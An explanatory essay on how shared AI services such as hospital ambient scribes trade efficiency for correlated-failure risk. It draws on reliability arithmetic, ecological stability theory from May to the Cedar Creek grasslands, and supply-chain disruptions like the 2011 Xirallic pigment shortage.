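# Efficiency and resilience in a civilization that depends on AI

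## What efficiency, resilience and correlated failure mean

Efficiency is the output a system obtains per unit of resources under normal conditions. Resilience is its ability to keep or regain function after a shock, including one nobody planned for. Modern economies owe much of their productivity to specialization and to fast, close connections between producers, but these can also make their parts fail together. This risk arises again with artificial intelligence (AI), because one system can take over the same task in thousands of places at once. The nine cases that follow come from ecology, supply networks, software, language models, financial markets, AI hardware and cloud services, power grids, human skill and the theory of collapse.

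After seeing a patient, a hospital doctor has to write down the complaint, the findings and the plan. Doctors have done this by hand, by dictating to a typist, or by typing into whatever record system their hospital owned. Many now use an ambient AI scribe, which records the conversation with the patient's consent and uses a large language model to draft a note for the clinician to review, edit and sign (*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*). In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 73% used AI to document encounters. About 77% used generative AI for some purpose, up from 32% a year earlier, and 53% kept their records with the same vendor, Epic.

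Hospitals do not yet all share one AI service. Among those that used generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from their records vendor, so many had both. Hospitals drew on fewer sources for some tasks. Of those that used AI to write messages to patients, 77% relied on their records vendor alone. The examples below assume a single shared service, which is a limiting case.

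AI scribes save doctors time, but estimates of how much vary widely. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, scribes cut documentation time by 72.6 seconds per encounter, or 28%. That is about 24 minutes over an eight-hour shift if the doctor uses the tool for all 20 patients. A review, *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, includes a smaller result from 3,442 physicians. Time spent on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users, so the reduction was only about 12 seconds greater for users.

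The loss doesn't show while the shared service is working. When each department kept notes its own way, a broken dictation machine affected only that department. An outage in a shared service stops work in every department at once, and some staff may no longer be quick at the old method. Outages of electronic records, an earlier shared service, give some idea of the effect. One comparison in the review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* found that patients who had surgery during an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards.

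### Slack, specialization and coupling

Redundancy is capacity that a system does not need in normal times but that can take over when something fails. Examples are a second scribe service under contract and a cupboard of paper forms. On most days this capacity looks like waste. Specialization means concentrating a task in those who do it best, so that others stop being able to do it. A hospital that hands its notes to a scribe gets a better note-taker, but over some years several hundred of its staff may lose the ability to take adequate notes themselves.

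Everyday performance is a poor guide to performance under stress. Northeastern University's *Study shows cities with bad traffic may be more resilient* describes research that measured the efficiency and resilience of road networks separately. Efficiency was the average annual delay per commuter, and resilience was the ability to absorb accidents and storms. Some cities with light traffic on normal days became severely congested when disrupted, while some cities with bad traffic coped rather well.

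Coupling is how quickly and strongly a change in one part of a system affects another. The sociologist Charles Perrow popularized the idea in *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book that grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance reaches other parts before anyone can step in. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary by the US agency for health-care quality, emphasizes that once such a process has begun, it must finish within a certain period. A loosely coupled system has slack, so a fault can stay in one place while people work out what to do about it.

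Perrow's second dimension was complexity, meaning interactions between parts that operators cannot foresee or readily understand. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. Neither is especially prone to disaster. Perrow claimed that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident that no one could have prevented. AHRQ PSNet counts hospitals as the only tightly coupled health-care organizations.

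Coupling depends on design as well as on the task. A doctor can finish a clinic note in the evening, so a scribe that fails at noon does little harm. If the pharmacy's software reads the same scribe's note and prepares drugs from it within minutes, there is no longer any slack.

Perrow distrusted added safeguards because they add complexity and so create new ways to fail. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) retell that case in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and accept Perrow's point about redundancy. They reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and designers can also remove hazards,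 simplify the system, or loosen the coupling between its parts.

Their best example is air traffic control, which other researchers had cited against Perrow as a complex, tightly coupled system that rarely fails. Dulac and colleagues answer that it is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. They divided the airspace into sectors with limited, controlled handoffs, and they keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to notice and correct a mistake. This argument seems right, and it removes most of the fatalism from Perrow's account without contradicting his diagnosis.

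### Three routes from a small fault to a large failure

Dependence can make a fault larger through a common cause, a cascade, or the loss of the fallback. Each later case mainly involves one or two of these.

A common-cause failure happens when several parts fail at once because they share a component, supplier, design or input. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes multiple failures "from shared root causes". Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, extend the idea to software and require both a shared cause and a mechanism that exposes several components to it. If the vendor of an AI scribe sends out a faulty update overnight, every hospital that installs it loses the tool by morning, although no hospital has affected any other. A monoculture, where many users rely on the same or nearly the same system, creates the conditions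 for such failures.

In a cascade, a failure spreads from one part to another because the parts depend on each other. Suppose only one hospital loses its scribe. Discharge summaries run late, beds stay occupied, patients wait in the emergency department, and ambulances divert to the next hospital, which then fills up too. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* documents part of this chain in southern Sweden, where a regional record system broke down after a planned update. Although no more patients than usual arrived, occupancy doubled in one emergency department and rose slightly in a second. It did not change in a third, which was small and rural.

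A fallback is an older or simpler way of doing a task, used when the main system is unavailable. Losing the fallback doesn't cause a failure, but it means that an interruption to the main system stops the task altogether, and the loss may go unnoticed until then. The Swedish staff had recently practised their backup routines because of the planned update, and the researchers suspect that an unprepared region would have fared worse. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* (Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 staff at an English teaching hospital whose electronic pathology system was down for three weeks. The hospital had formal guidance for an outage, but people mostly improvised. It recorded no harm to patients, though the staff disagreed sharply about how close they had come to it. When no fallback can take over in time, the main system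 becomes a single point of failure, which is a part whose loss stops the whole operation.

The routes need different remedies. A second supplier protects against a vendor's faulty update but doesn't help a hospital filling with its neighbour's patients; that hospital needs spare beds. People keep their skill with paper forms only if they use them now and then.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

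Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and even a little correlation has a large effect.

Suppose a hospital can switch between two scribe services, each of which is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. But suppose a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as an outage at a data center that both use. That cause takes down both services 0.1% of the time. Each service also fails by itself 0.9% of the time, and those failures coincide about 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. Both services are then down for a total of 0.001081 of the time, or about 0.108%, which is roughly eleven times as much as if all their failures were independent.

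| Services available | All down, if independent | All down, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% (88 hours a year) | 1% (88 hours a year) |
| Two | 0.01% (53 minutes) | 0.108% (9.5 hours) |
| Three | 0.0001% (32 seconds) | 0.1001% (8.8 hours) |

Adding a third service with the same shared cause of failure cuts the hospital's joint downtime by about 40 minutes a year. Adding one that is no more reliable but avoids the shared cause by using a different data center cuts it from 9.5 hours to about six minutes.

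In general, if each service is down a fraction p of the time and a share b of its failures has the common cause, both are down at once for a fraction of about b·p + ((1 − b)·p)² of the time. The first term, which covers the common cause, is larger than the second when b is greater than about p. If both services improve until each is down only 0.1% of the time, but a tenth of their failures still has the common cause, they fail together about a hundred times as often as independence would predict, up from about eleven times before the improvement. Joint failures become rarer in absolute terms, but multiplying the two failure rates now underestimates them by a much larger factor.

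A related formula covers parts that vary by degree instead of simply working or failing. Take N parts, each with variance s² (the usual measure of spread around the mean), and let r be the average correlation between pairs. The variance of their average is

(1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The formula comes from writing the variance of the sum as a table with N rows and N columns. Each of the N cells on the diagonal holds s². Each of the other N(N − 1) cells holds, on average, r·s², the amount by which two parts move together. Adding up all the cells gives the variance of the sum, and dividing by N² gives the variance of the average, which can be rearranged into the formula. Adding parts shrinks the first term toward zero because the accidents specific to each part cancel out. The second term, which reflects movement common to all the parts, stays because the number of pairs grows about as fast as the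 N² that divides it.

Investors know this as the limit to diversification. *Isotropic Correlation Models for the Cross-Section of Equity Returns* (Giller, 2024) restates it as an effective number of independent parts. If every pair among N parts has the same correlation r, the effective number is N/(1 + (N − 1)r), which can never exceed 1/r when r is positive. Pairwise correlations between shares are typically about 20%, so a portfolio of hundreds or thousands of companies spreads risk no better than about five independent ones would. This figure is simplified, because it treats every pair as equally correlated. The limit also applies to information. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones.

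For the scribe services above, r is about 0.1. With a hundred of them, an average of 1% are down at any time, whether or not their failures have a common cause. The standard deviation of that share, its typical swing, is 1 percentage point if the services fail independently and 3.3 points with the common cause. Adding more services would never bring the latter below 3.1. These figures understate the difference because variance combines moderately bad days and catastrophic ones in a single number. With the common cause, all hundred services are down together for nearly nine hours in an average year, which would never happen in practice if they failed independently.

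### Average loss and worst-case loss

Sharing can still make sense, because a shared service can be much more reliable than the local methods it replaces. Failures then become rarer, but each one is larger.

*No paper, but the same routines*, a study of two Norwegian hospitals that had given up paper records, reports that one senior physician recalled running around almost every night looking for a paper file. The physician guessed that doctors could get perhaps 80–90% of the information they needed with paper records, compared with close to 100% with the electronic record, even counting outages. This is one person's estimate, but the direction is plausible. Most of the physicians still found the thought of downtime frightening, which is reasonable even if access is better overall, because an outage affects every patient in the building rather than just the one whose file is missing.

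Suppose a hundred hospitals each run a local records system that is down 2% of the time, independently of the others. On average, two hospitals are without records at any moment, and it would be very rare for ten to be without them at once. If all the hospitals move to a shared service that is down only 0.5% of the time, the average falls to 0.5, but all hundred are without records at the same time for about 44 hours a year.

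Whether they should have moved depends on how harm grows with the number of hospitals affected. If each outage does the same damage regardless of how many other hospitals are down, the shared service is four times better. But neighbours can take in a hospital's patients only if they are still running themselves. If harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals down at once, the shared service is about eight times worse, even with the same failure rates. Much of the disagreement over concentration depends on how harm grows, which is seldom measured.

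### When the trade-off is real

Many writers assume that making a system more resilient makes it less efficient. In *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, written in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi (2020) said that generations of computing students had been trained to judge algorithms by efficiency alone. Vardi took the contrast from the columnist William Galston, who defines efficiency as "optimal adaptation to an existing environment" and resilience as the capacity to adapt when the environment changes. An example from evolutionary theory supports this contrast. Simulated annealing, a search method that improves a solution through many small changes, generally beats algorithms that imitate sexual reproduction, yet animals reproduce sexually. Vardi cites the explanation that sex favours genes that work well with many different genes, which helps a species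 when conditions change.

Efficiency and resilience trade off only in a system that already uses its resources well. If every feasible design for a hospital's records were plotted on a chart of efficiency against resilience, designs on the outer edge could gain one only by losing some of the other. Most real systems lie inside that edge, where both can rise. A hospital with two overlapping record systems that always fail together could gain efficiency and resilience by scrapping one and spending part of the saving on drills with paper forms. Dulac and colleagues similarly argue that designers choose tightly coupled, complex systems for their functionality and efficiency, but that simpler, decoupled ones "can usually achieve the same basic goals".

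An AI system has to be compared with the arrangement it replaced, which failed too. Evidence that people depend on the system, or that it sometimes fails, is not enough. Each assessment has to establish whether the change made large simultaneous losses more likely, whether the drop in ordinary losses was worth any added risk, and whether another design could have kept most of the gain with less of the risk.

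## Ecosystems: when diversity stabilizes and when it does not

Since the 1950s ecologists have argued over whether a community with many species and many links between them is more stable than a simple one. Robert MacArthur reasoned in 1955 that a predator with several kinds of prey has several routes to its food, so a bad year for one prey does it little harm. In *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), Charles Elton argued that simple communities are easily upset, citing pest outbreaks in single-crop fields and invasions of islands with few species. Both men thought of a link between species mainly as an alternative route, but a link can also carry a disturbance from one species to the next. In a web of hundreds of species, it is hard to guess which effect will be larger.

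### May's condition

Computer runs by Gardner and Ashby, with 4 to 10 variables, had suggested that large systems with random links lose their stability quite suddenly as the links multiply. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, calculated the point at which this happens in ecological communities.

He started from a community at equilibrium, with every population constant, and imagined pushing each population slightly away from its usual level. Write xᵢ for the deviation of species i. While the deviations are small, their effects simply add up:

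dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ mᵢⱼxⱼ

The term −xᵢ represents self-regulation, the tendency of a species left alone to return to its usual level. May gave every species the same rate of return, 1. The number mᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i. With probability C, this effect is drawn at random from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Otherwise it is zero.

In a community of S species, then, about SC others push on each one. The pushes have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, as the variance formula for independent parts implies. The sum comes to about σ√(SC) times a typical deviation, while the pull back toward equilibrium is 1 times the deviation. Deviations die away if the pull is stronger:

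σ√(SC) < 1

This shortcut happens to give the right answer. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) gives the full argument, which uses eigenvalues. Some patterns of deviation keep their shape while they grow or shrink. Each has an eigenvalue whose real part is the pattern's growth rate, so the pattern shrinks if the real part is negative. The eigenvalues of a large random community fill a disk in the complex plane, centered at −1, with radius σ√(SC). All patterns shrink only if the whole disk lies to the left of zero, so the radius must be below 1.

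Suppose a tenth of the possible links exist (C = 0.1) and σ = 0.3. With 100 species, σ√(SC) is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, and the community is stable. With 200 species, it is 0.3 × √20 = 1.34, and the community is unstable. The limit is about 111 species. Every species in the larger community would still recover by itself, so the instability comes entirely from the links. Their strength matters more than their number, since doubling σ has the same effect as quadrupling the number of species.

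Instability in this sense means only that the community moves away from this equilibrium after the slightest disturbance. It may lose species in the process, and the remaining community may then stabilize.

### What random webs lack

Tropical forests and coral reefs hold many more species than May's calculations seem to allow, so real communities must differ from his in some important way. Allesina and Tang kept his method but specified whether linked species were predator and prey, mutualists, or competitors. When predators multiply, their prey become scarce, and the scarcity reduces the number of predators again. A plant and its pollinator instead reinforce each other's gains and losses. Competition also reinforces change, because when one competitor gains, the other shrinks and leaves more for the first.

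A review, *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), includes a version of May's condition that covers these cases:

σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < 1

Here ρ is the correlation between the effects that two linked species have on each other. In May's random webs it is zero. If the effects follow a bell curve, ρ is −0.64 when every pair consists of a predator and its prey, and +0.64 when each pair is equally likely to be mutualistic or competitive. For C = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the limit is 111 species in May's webs, about 840 in the predator–prey case, and 41 in the mix of mutualism and competition. All three communities can have the same link strengths and differ only in how those links are paired.

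Allesina and Tang also simulated communities of each kind, including some with more realistic feeding patterns. The table gives their results for C = 0.1 and σ = 0.25.

| Kind of community | Most species at which at least half of 1,000 simulated webs were stable |
|---|---|
| Mutualism only | 41 |
| Mutualism and competition mixed | 58 |
| Competition only | 62 |
| Random (May's case) | 168 |
| Predator–prey, with a realistic feeding pattern (niche model) | 461 |
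| Predator–prey, unstructured | 1,201 |

Webs with the realistic pattern were less stable than unstructured ones, which surprised ecologists who had expected food-web structure to help. The realistic webs were still far more stable than May's random web.

Many ecologists had credited weak links with steadying food webs, and May noted that species with many links ought to have weak ones. If every link weakens, σ falls and the community becomes more stable. Allesina and Tang kept σ the same but made the strengths more unequal, with many weak links and a few strong ones. Predator–prey webs then became less stable, mixtures of competition and mutualism became more stable, and random webs didn't change. In a predator–prey web, the damping comes from the link between the two partners, and a weak link damps less. If all the effects had the same size, ρ would be −1 and the limit on the number of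 species would vanish.

Real food webs nonetheless contain mostly weak links. Allesina and Tang make the sensible conjecture that weak links and realistic structure may stabilize a food web together, even though neither does so alone. This could happen, for instance, if predators with many kinds of prey affect each kind only slightly.

Separate compartments also help, and much of the benefit comes from keeping instability in one compartment from spreading to the others. In May's comparison, practically no communities of 12 species with 15% of the possible links were stable. When he grouped the same number of links into three separate blocks of four species, 35% of the communities were stable. Because the blocks are independent, each must be stable about 70% of the time, and all three are unstable at once in only about 3% of cases.

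Dividing a large community into groups would not by itself make it stable. Suppose the unstable community of 200 species is split into two halves of 100. If all the links between the halves move inside them, C doubles within each half, σ√(SC) is still 1.34, and both halves are unstable. If those links disappear instead, σ√(SC) falls to 0.95 in each half, and both are stable. A large system therefore gains stability by losing links, but it also loses whatever those links carried.

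Jacquet and colleagues (2016) found no relationship between complexity and stability in real ecosystems. *Dynamic stability of complex networks* (2020) offers one explanation, which is that the way a network is wired and the way its parts behave together produce patterns that a random matrix lacks. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, revisits May's argument without random matrices and disputes his broad conclusion. The mathematics of the random case still holds, but we can't infer much about an ecosystem's stability from the number of species and links without knowing how the links are arranged.

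### Speed of return and size of shock

May's condition concerns tiny disturbances around one equilibrium. The ecologist C. S. Holling thought this missed what matters most about ecosystems. He distinguished engineering resilience, how fast a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, from ecological resilience, how large a disturbance it can absorb before it shifts into a different state.

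Stability and resilience do not always occur together. A shallow lake may clear after each small pulse of fertilizer, but a larger pulse can feed enough algae to shade out the plants on the bottom, and the water then stays murky for years. Holling's favorite example, in a 1973 paper, was the opposite case. In the forests of eastern Canada, outbreaks of spruce budworm kill large numbers of mature fir trees every few decades. The populations fluctuate widely, but the forest renews itself and persists.

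Most service statistics measure engineering resilience. Operators may know that a hospital's record system usually restarts within twenty minutes of an ordinary fault, but they can't learn much from this about whether the hospital could keep working through the loss of a data center. Resilience to shocks nobody planned for is closer to Holling's ecological resilience, which is much harder to measure because it takes a large shock to find the limit.

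### The Cedar Creek grasslands

The best-known field evidence comes from prairie plots at Cedar Creek in Minnesota and uses yet another measure, the steadiness of plant growth from year to year. *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands* (Tilman and Downing, 1994) covers 11 years of observations there, including the worst drought in half a century, in 1987 and 1988. Plots with more plant species before the drought resisted it better. The relationship was curved, so losing a species mattered most where few were left.

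This study observed existing grassland, where plots with different numbers of species may also have differed in their soil or history. Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, controlled the number of species. They laid out 168 plots, each nine meters square, and randomly assigned each one 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species, drawn at random from a list of 18 perennials. They weeded out everything else three or four times a year. Each August from 1996 to 2005, they clipped, dried and weighed strips of vegetation from every plot. Rainfall in the growing season varied more than twofold over the decade, so they could see how the plots responded to wetter and drier years.

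The researchers measured each plot's stability by dividing its mean yield by the standard deviation over the years, after removing any long-term trend. Plots with 16 species were on average about 70% more stable than plots with one. But the more species a plot contained, the more each species' own yield fluctuated relative to its size.

Tilman and colleagues tested three explanations for the steadier total. They found no sign that species offset each other more in richer plots, with one growing as another shrank. The data supported the other two explanations, averaging (which ecologists call the portfolio effect) and overyielding (mixtures produce more in total).

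How much averaging helps depends on how fluctuations grow with population size. If the variance of a species' yield rises as its mean to the power z, then dividing a fixed total equally among N independent species divides the variance of the total by N^(z−1). At Cedar Creek, z was 1.60, so sixteen equal and independent species would have cut the standard deviation by a little more than half, making the plot about 2.3 times as stable. The plot was actually 1.7 times as stable, even with some help from overyielding. A shortfall is to be expected, since the species were not equally common and all lived through the same weather. This value of z also helps explain why individual species fluctuated more in mixtures. Each had a smaller population there, and when z is below 2, smaller populations vary more relative to their size.

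Plots with 16 species also produced, on average, 180% more plant matter than single-species plots between 2001 and 2005. Diversity both raised output and steadied it, so there was no trade-off between efficiency and resilience at Cedar Creek. But the single-species average includes poor performers, because the researchers chose the species at random. A farmer would compare the mixture with the best single crop, and the gap would be smaller.

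Other experiments suggest that the benefit is less general. In an eight-week drought experiment that Tilman and colleagues discuss, plots lost the same proportion of their growth regardless of their diversity. In *Species richness effects on grassland recovery from drought depend on community*, researchers kept rain off grasslands for 72 to 98 days, and growth fell by 30%. Having more species did not limit the loss, but it helped plots recover in grassland of low productivity only.

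*Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* describes an experiment with small laboratory communities in which diversity had a positive net effect on stability overall, but the effect shrank as the number of species rose. The researchers tentatively attribute this decline to a trade-off between fast growth and toughness. A richer mixture is more likely to contain a species that grows very fast in good conditions, and if fast growth comes at the expense of toughness, the mixture can lose more when conditions turn bad.

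### Insurance needs different responses

The usual argument that diversity stabilizes ecosystems is the insurance hypothesis, which Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau set out in 1999. According to this hypothesis, diversity protects an ecosystem because species that do the same job respond differently to the same environmental change.

One grass might yield 10 tonnes from a field in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, while another yields 4 tonnes in a wet year and 10 in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, either grass alone averages 7 tonnes, but a field with half of each yields 7 tonnes every year. If the grass that is doing well also spreads into the space that the other leaves, the field yields more than 7. Yachi and Loreau identified both effects, less variation and a higher average. But planting ten grasses that all respond like the first would add redundancy without insuring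 against drought, because the field would still yield 10 tonnes in a wet year and 4 in a dry one.

At Cedar Creek, Tilman and colleagues found that species did not offset each other more in plots with more species. This result counts only against a strong version of the hypothesis, because species still steady the total when their fluctuations are independent, or even imperfectly correlated, just as shares do in a mixed portfolio.

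Field studies disagree about how much of the stability comes from asynchrony, in which species have good and bad years at different times. Loreau (2019) names asynchronous responses to the environment as the main mechanism of insurance. However, *Climate variability reduces biomass stability in species-rich grasslands, depending on management* (Herion et al., 2026) found that averaging generally contributed most in meadows and pastures. The experiment in *Nitrogen and CO2 enrichment interact to decrease biodiversity impact on complementarity* repeated the Cedar Creek pattern of steadier totals and less steady individual species, but attributed it to greater asynchrony.

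The most direct support comes from a large tree-planting experiment described in *Species richness stabilizes productivity via asynchrony and drought-tolerance diversity*. Growth was more asynchronous among species in mixtures that had more species or whose species differed more in drought tolerance. This asynchrony reduced the swings in a mixture's overall growth. Adding species also directly increased those swings by about as much as asynchrony reduced them, while average growth rose. *Response diversity is a major driver of temporal stability* (Danet et al., 2025) also gives differences in species' responses a leading role in stabilizing food webs, which include predators as well as plants. Different responses can clearly steady an ecosystem, though simple averaging often accounts for much of the stability.

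*The illusion of functional stability* applies the distinction to microbes in a partly natural, partly engineered water system. Many of the microbes carry genes for the same function. The study combined this redundancy with a measure of how differently the microbes' gene activity changed when conditions changed, and found that the amount of redundancy was a poor guide to the amount of insurance.

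A steady total can also hide a risk of extinction. In the model food webs of *Species-rich ecosystems are vulnerable to cascading extinctions in an increasingly variable world*, the combined abundance of plants was steadier when there were more species, especially if they responded differently to the environment. But each species had a smaller population, and the species-rich webs were vulnerable to cascades of extinction when the environment varied more.

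### Ulanowicz's balance of efficiency and redundancy

The theoretical ecologist Robert Ulanowicz tried to measure the trade-off with one number. His measure applies to any network through which something flows, such as food energy, money or freight. Wei and Zhou (2026) state it compactly in *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks*.

Let pᵢⱼ be the share of all flow that goes from node i to node j, pᵢ the share that leaves i, and qⱼ the share that arrives at j. Ulanowicz's efficiency is

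A = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢqⱼ))

which measures how much one learns about a flow's destination from knowing its origin. His redundancy is

B = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢqⱼ / pᵢⱼ²)

which measures the choice of routes that remains. The balance between them is α = A/(A + B), and resilience is R = −α ln α. This kind of efficiency is narrower than output per unit of resources. A network can send everything along fixed routes and still waste most of it.

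In a ring of three nodes, each node sends all its flow to the next. Each flow is 1/3 of the total, so every node sends and receives 1/3. Then A = ln((1/3)/(1/9)) = ln 3 = 1.10. The origin of a flow determines its destination, so B = 0 and α = 1. R is zero because no flow has another route if a link breaks.

If every node instead sends equal amounts to the other two, there are six flows of 1/6, and each node still sends and receives 1/3. A falls to ln((1/6)/(1/9)) = ln 1.5 = 0.41. B rises to ln((1/9)/(1/36)) = ln 4 = 1.39. So α = 0.41/1.79 = 0.23, and R is about 0.34.

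R reaches its maximum of about 0.37 at α = 1/e, which is also about 0.37. Ulanowicz and his followers consider this the best balance and hold that lasting ecosystems tend toward it. Wei and Zhou showed that a network with only two nodes can't reach it, because there is never a second route and α is always 1. With three or more nodes, at least one pattern of flows has α = 1/e. They proved this by gradually blending the fully connected network into the ring. This changes α continuously from below 1/e to 1, so it must pass through 1/e.

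The proof allows flow between any two nodes, but a real network may lack the links needed to reach the optimum. Wei and Zhou show that a ring of more than four nodes cannot reach it if nodes exchange flow only with their immediate neighbors, in the same proportions everywhere. They also show that at the optimum of a very large symmetric network where each node has one main outgoing link, about 54% of the flow runs along the main links and the other 46% is spread over a great many weak ones.

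None of this shows that networks near 1/e fail less often. The peak is at 1/e because Ulanowicz chose the function −α ln α, whose slope is zero where ln α = −1. If he had chosen −α² ln α, which is also zero at α = 0 and α = 1, the peak would be at 0.61. According to Wei and Zhou, he was inspired by ecosystems whose α was often close to 1/e, so it would be circular to cite those ecosystems as proof that 1/e is best. Testing this would require following many networks with different values of α through comparable shocks and recording what each one lost.

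The measure also leaves out spare capacity and shared causes of failure, which determine whether a network survives. It counts a second route even if that route is already full or would fail from the same cause as the first.

Researchers still apply the formula to human systems. In *Dynamic structural resilience of international staple food trade networks*, Wei and Zhou (2025) applied it to trade in maize, rice, soybeans and wheat from 1986 to 2022, and warned that heavy concentration may make the soybean trade less resilient. The warning is reasonable, but it rests more on the formula than on records of food failing to arrive. Their finding that the rice trade is the most resilient of the four is less trustworthy, because their table of leading rice exporters has Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine at the top in every year it covers and omits India and Thailand, which suggests a data error.

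### From prairies to engineered systems

Allesina and Tang point out that their conditions hold for any system of differential equations at an equilibrium, whether or not it describes living things. The conditions therefore apply to some engineered systems, such as machines under automatic control. They don't apply to a group of hospitals that share a record service, because an outage is not a small deviation from equilibrium and nobody could measure σ for such a group. Two qualitative lessons still apply to the hospitals.

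Strong self-regulation lets a system have more connections and remain stable. If each part returns to normal at rate d instead of 1, the condition becomes σ√(SC) < d. Doubling d raises the limit in the earlier example from 111 species to 444. Stocks, spare staff and local controls have a similar effect in an economy, since they let a part recover before its trouble reaches others.

The direction of the feedback can matter more than the number of links. When one part of a system is strained, a link that lets it draw on an unstrained part can damp the disturbance, as long as the unstrained part has capacity to spare. When both are strained at once, the same link spreads the damage.

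The ecological idea that applies best to AI is the insurance hypothesis, which holds that diversity stabilizes an ecosystem when its species respond differently to the same stress. Two AI scribes from different brands that run in the same data center can fail together, just as two species of grass can wilt in the same drought.

Some of ecology's reassuring findings about diversity do not apply to human services. Researchers at Cedar Creek measured success by the total weight of vegetation, so a gram of one grass could make up for a gram of another. Many human services cannot replace each other like this. If one hospital loses its records, its patients gain nothing when a neighboring hospital's records work unusually well that day. An economy can therefore keep its total output steady while people who depend on one part of it suffer badly, just as the prairie's total vegetation stayed steady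 while its individual species fluctuated.

Today's ecosystems are also the ones that survived a very long series of shocks. Engineers and managers can put a new arrangement into use everywhere within a few years, before any severe shock has tested it. David Manheim, who proposed the fragile world hypothesis about technological civilization, draws the same contrast with biology. Plants of one species also differ genetically, so a disease or a drought seldom kills all of them, whereas copies of a program are identical.

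Unlike a prairie, engineers can test two systems before anyone has to depend on them, by deliberately exposing both to the same fault and seeing whether both fail.

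## Supply networks: why small shocks can stop production

Car makers discovered that they depended on the same factory only when a disaster closed it. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan and shut the plant at Onahama where the German company Merck made Xirallic, a pigment that gives metallic paint its shimmer. The building suffered only some damage, but according to SCI's *In the aftermath of the Japanese quake* (2011), it stayed closed mainly because it had no electricity or other utilities and was close to the stricken Fukushima nuclear plant. Chrysler, Toyota, General Motors and Ford all used the pigment, and CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011) reported that no other factory in the world made it.

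Merck sold Xirallic to paint manufacturers, so LaRocco, in *Ford cars*, calls Merck a second-tier supplier. A car maker could buy paint from several companies and still depend on one Xirallic factory. Calvó López and Golub, in *America's supply chains are a disaster waiting to happen*, call this a diamond-shaped network. It widens from the buyer to several suppliers, then narrows further up the chain, where the buyer can't see it.

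About two weeks after the earthquake, Valdes-Dapena (2011) reported in *Ford, Chrysler restrict colors for new cars* that Ford had asked dealers to stop ordering its largest trucks in Tuxedo Black and that Chrysler was restricting ten colors. Merck restarted production on May 8. In the meantime, nobody had gone without a car, and Ford had not changed its production plans.

Sheffi and Lynn (2014), in *Systemic Supply Chain Risk*, object that a few buyers being unable to get an Audi in a certain black hardly counts as a systemic failure. But they also describe how little the car makers knew about which parts were at risk. Three days after the earthquake, General Motors had identified 390 part numbers at risk. The count kept rising for eleven weeks and peaked at 5,850, because suppliers several tiers up don't readily disclose where they buy. Engineers found substitutes quickly enough that production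 barely suffered.

As car makers specialized, they came to share suppliers. Around 1930 Ford made every component of its cars at one complex on the River Rouge, with its own steel mill and power plant, so a rival's collapse or a tsunami in Japan would not have affected it. By 2008 Ford's chief executive was asking Congress to rescue his competitors, because more than 90% of their suppliers were also Ford's. *Pattern-detection in the global automotive industry* (2023) found the same overlap worldwide. When suppliers are shared, the closure of one can stop several car makers. A 1997 fire at a Japanese plant that made valves for Toyota stopped only Toyota's factories, but a 2007 earthquake in Japan that closed a maker of $1.50 piston rings stopped Toyota, Nissan, Honda and Subaru together.

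Buying from specialists is nonetheless worth a lot. In parts of India where lawsuits take years, factory owners don't trust outside suppliers and do more of the work themselves. Calvó López and Golub, in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains*, describe a shirt factory that pays people to embroider by hand, although a specialist with a machine could do it faster and more cheaply.

### Tracing the earthquake through Japan

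Xirallic became famous because it was so unusual. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) measured how far the effects of the same disaster spread through supply links in general. It used records from a credit-reporting agency that had asked firms across Japan to name their suppliers and customers. The records covered roughly half of the country's firms, including about 21,000 in the disaster area. The researchers compared the sales growth of firms one or more links away from the area with that of firms further off.

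| Firm's link to the disaster area | Fall in sales growth the following year |
|---|---|
| Customer of a firm there | 3.8 percentage points |
| Customer of such a customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier to a firm there | 3.1 |
| Supplier to such a supplier | 2.1 |

Growth at firms inside the area fell 3.3 percentage points relative to all other firms. Their direct customers therefore did about as badly as they did, although the two comparisons use different control groups.

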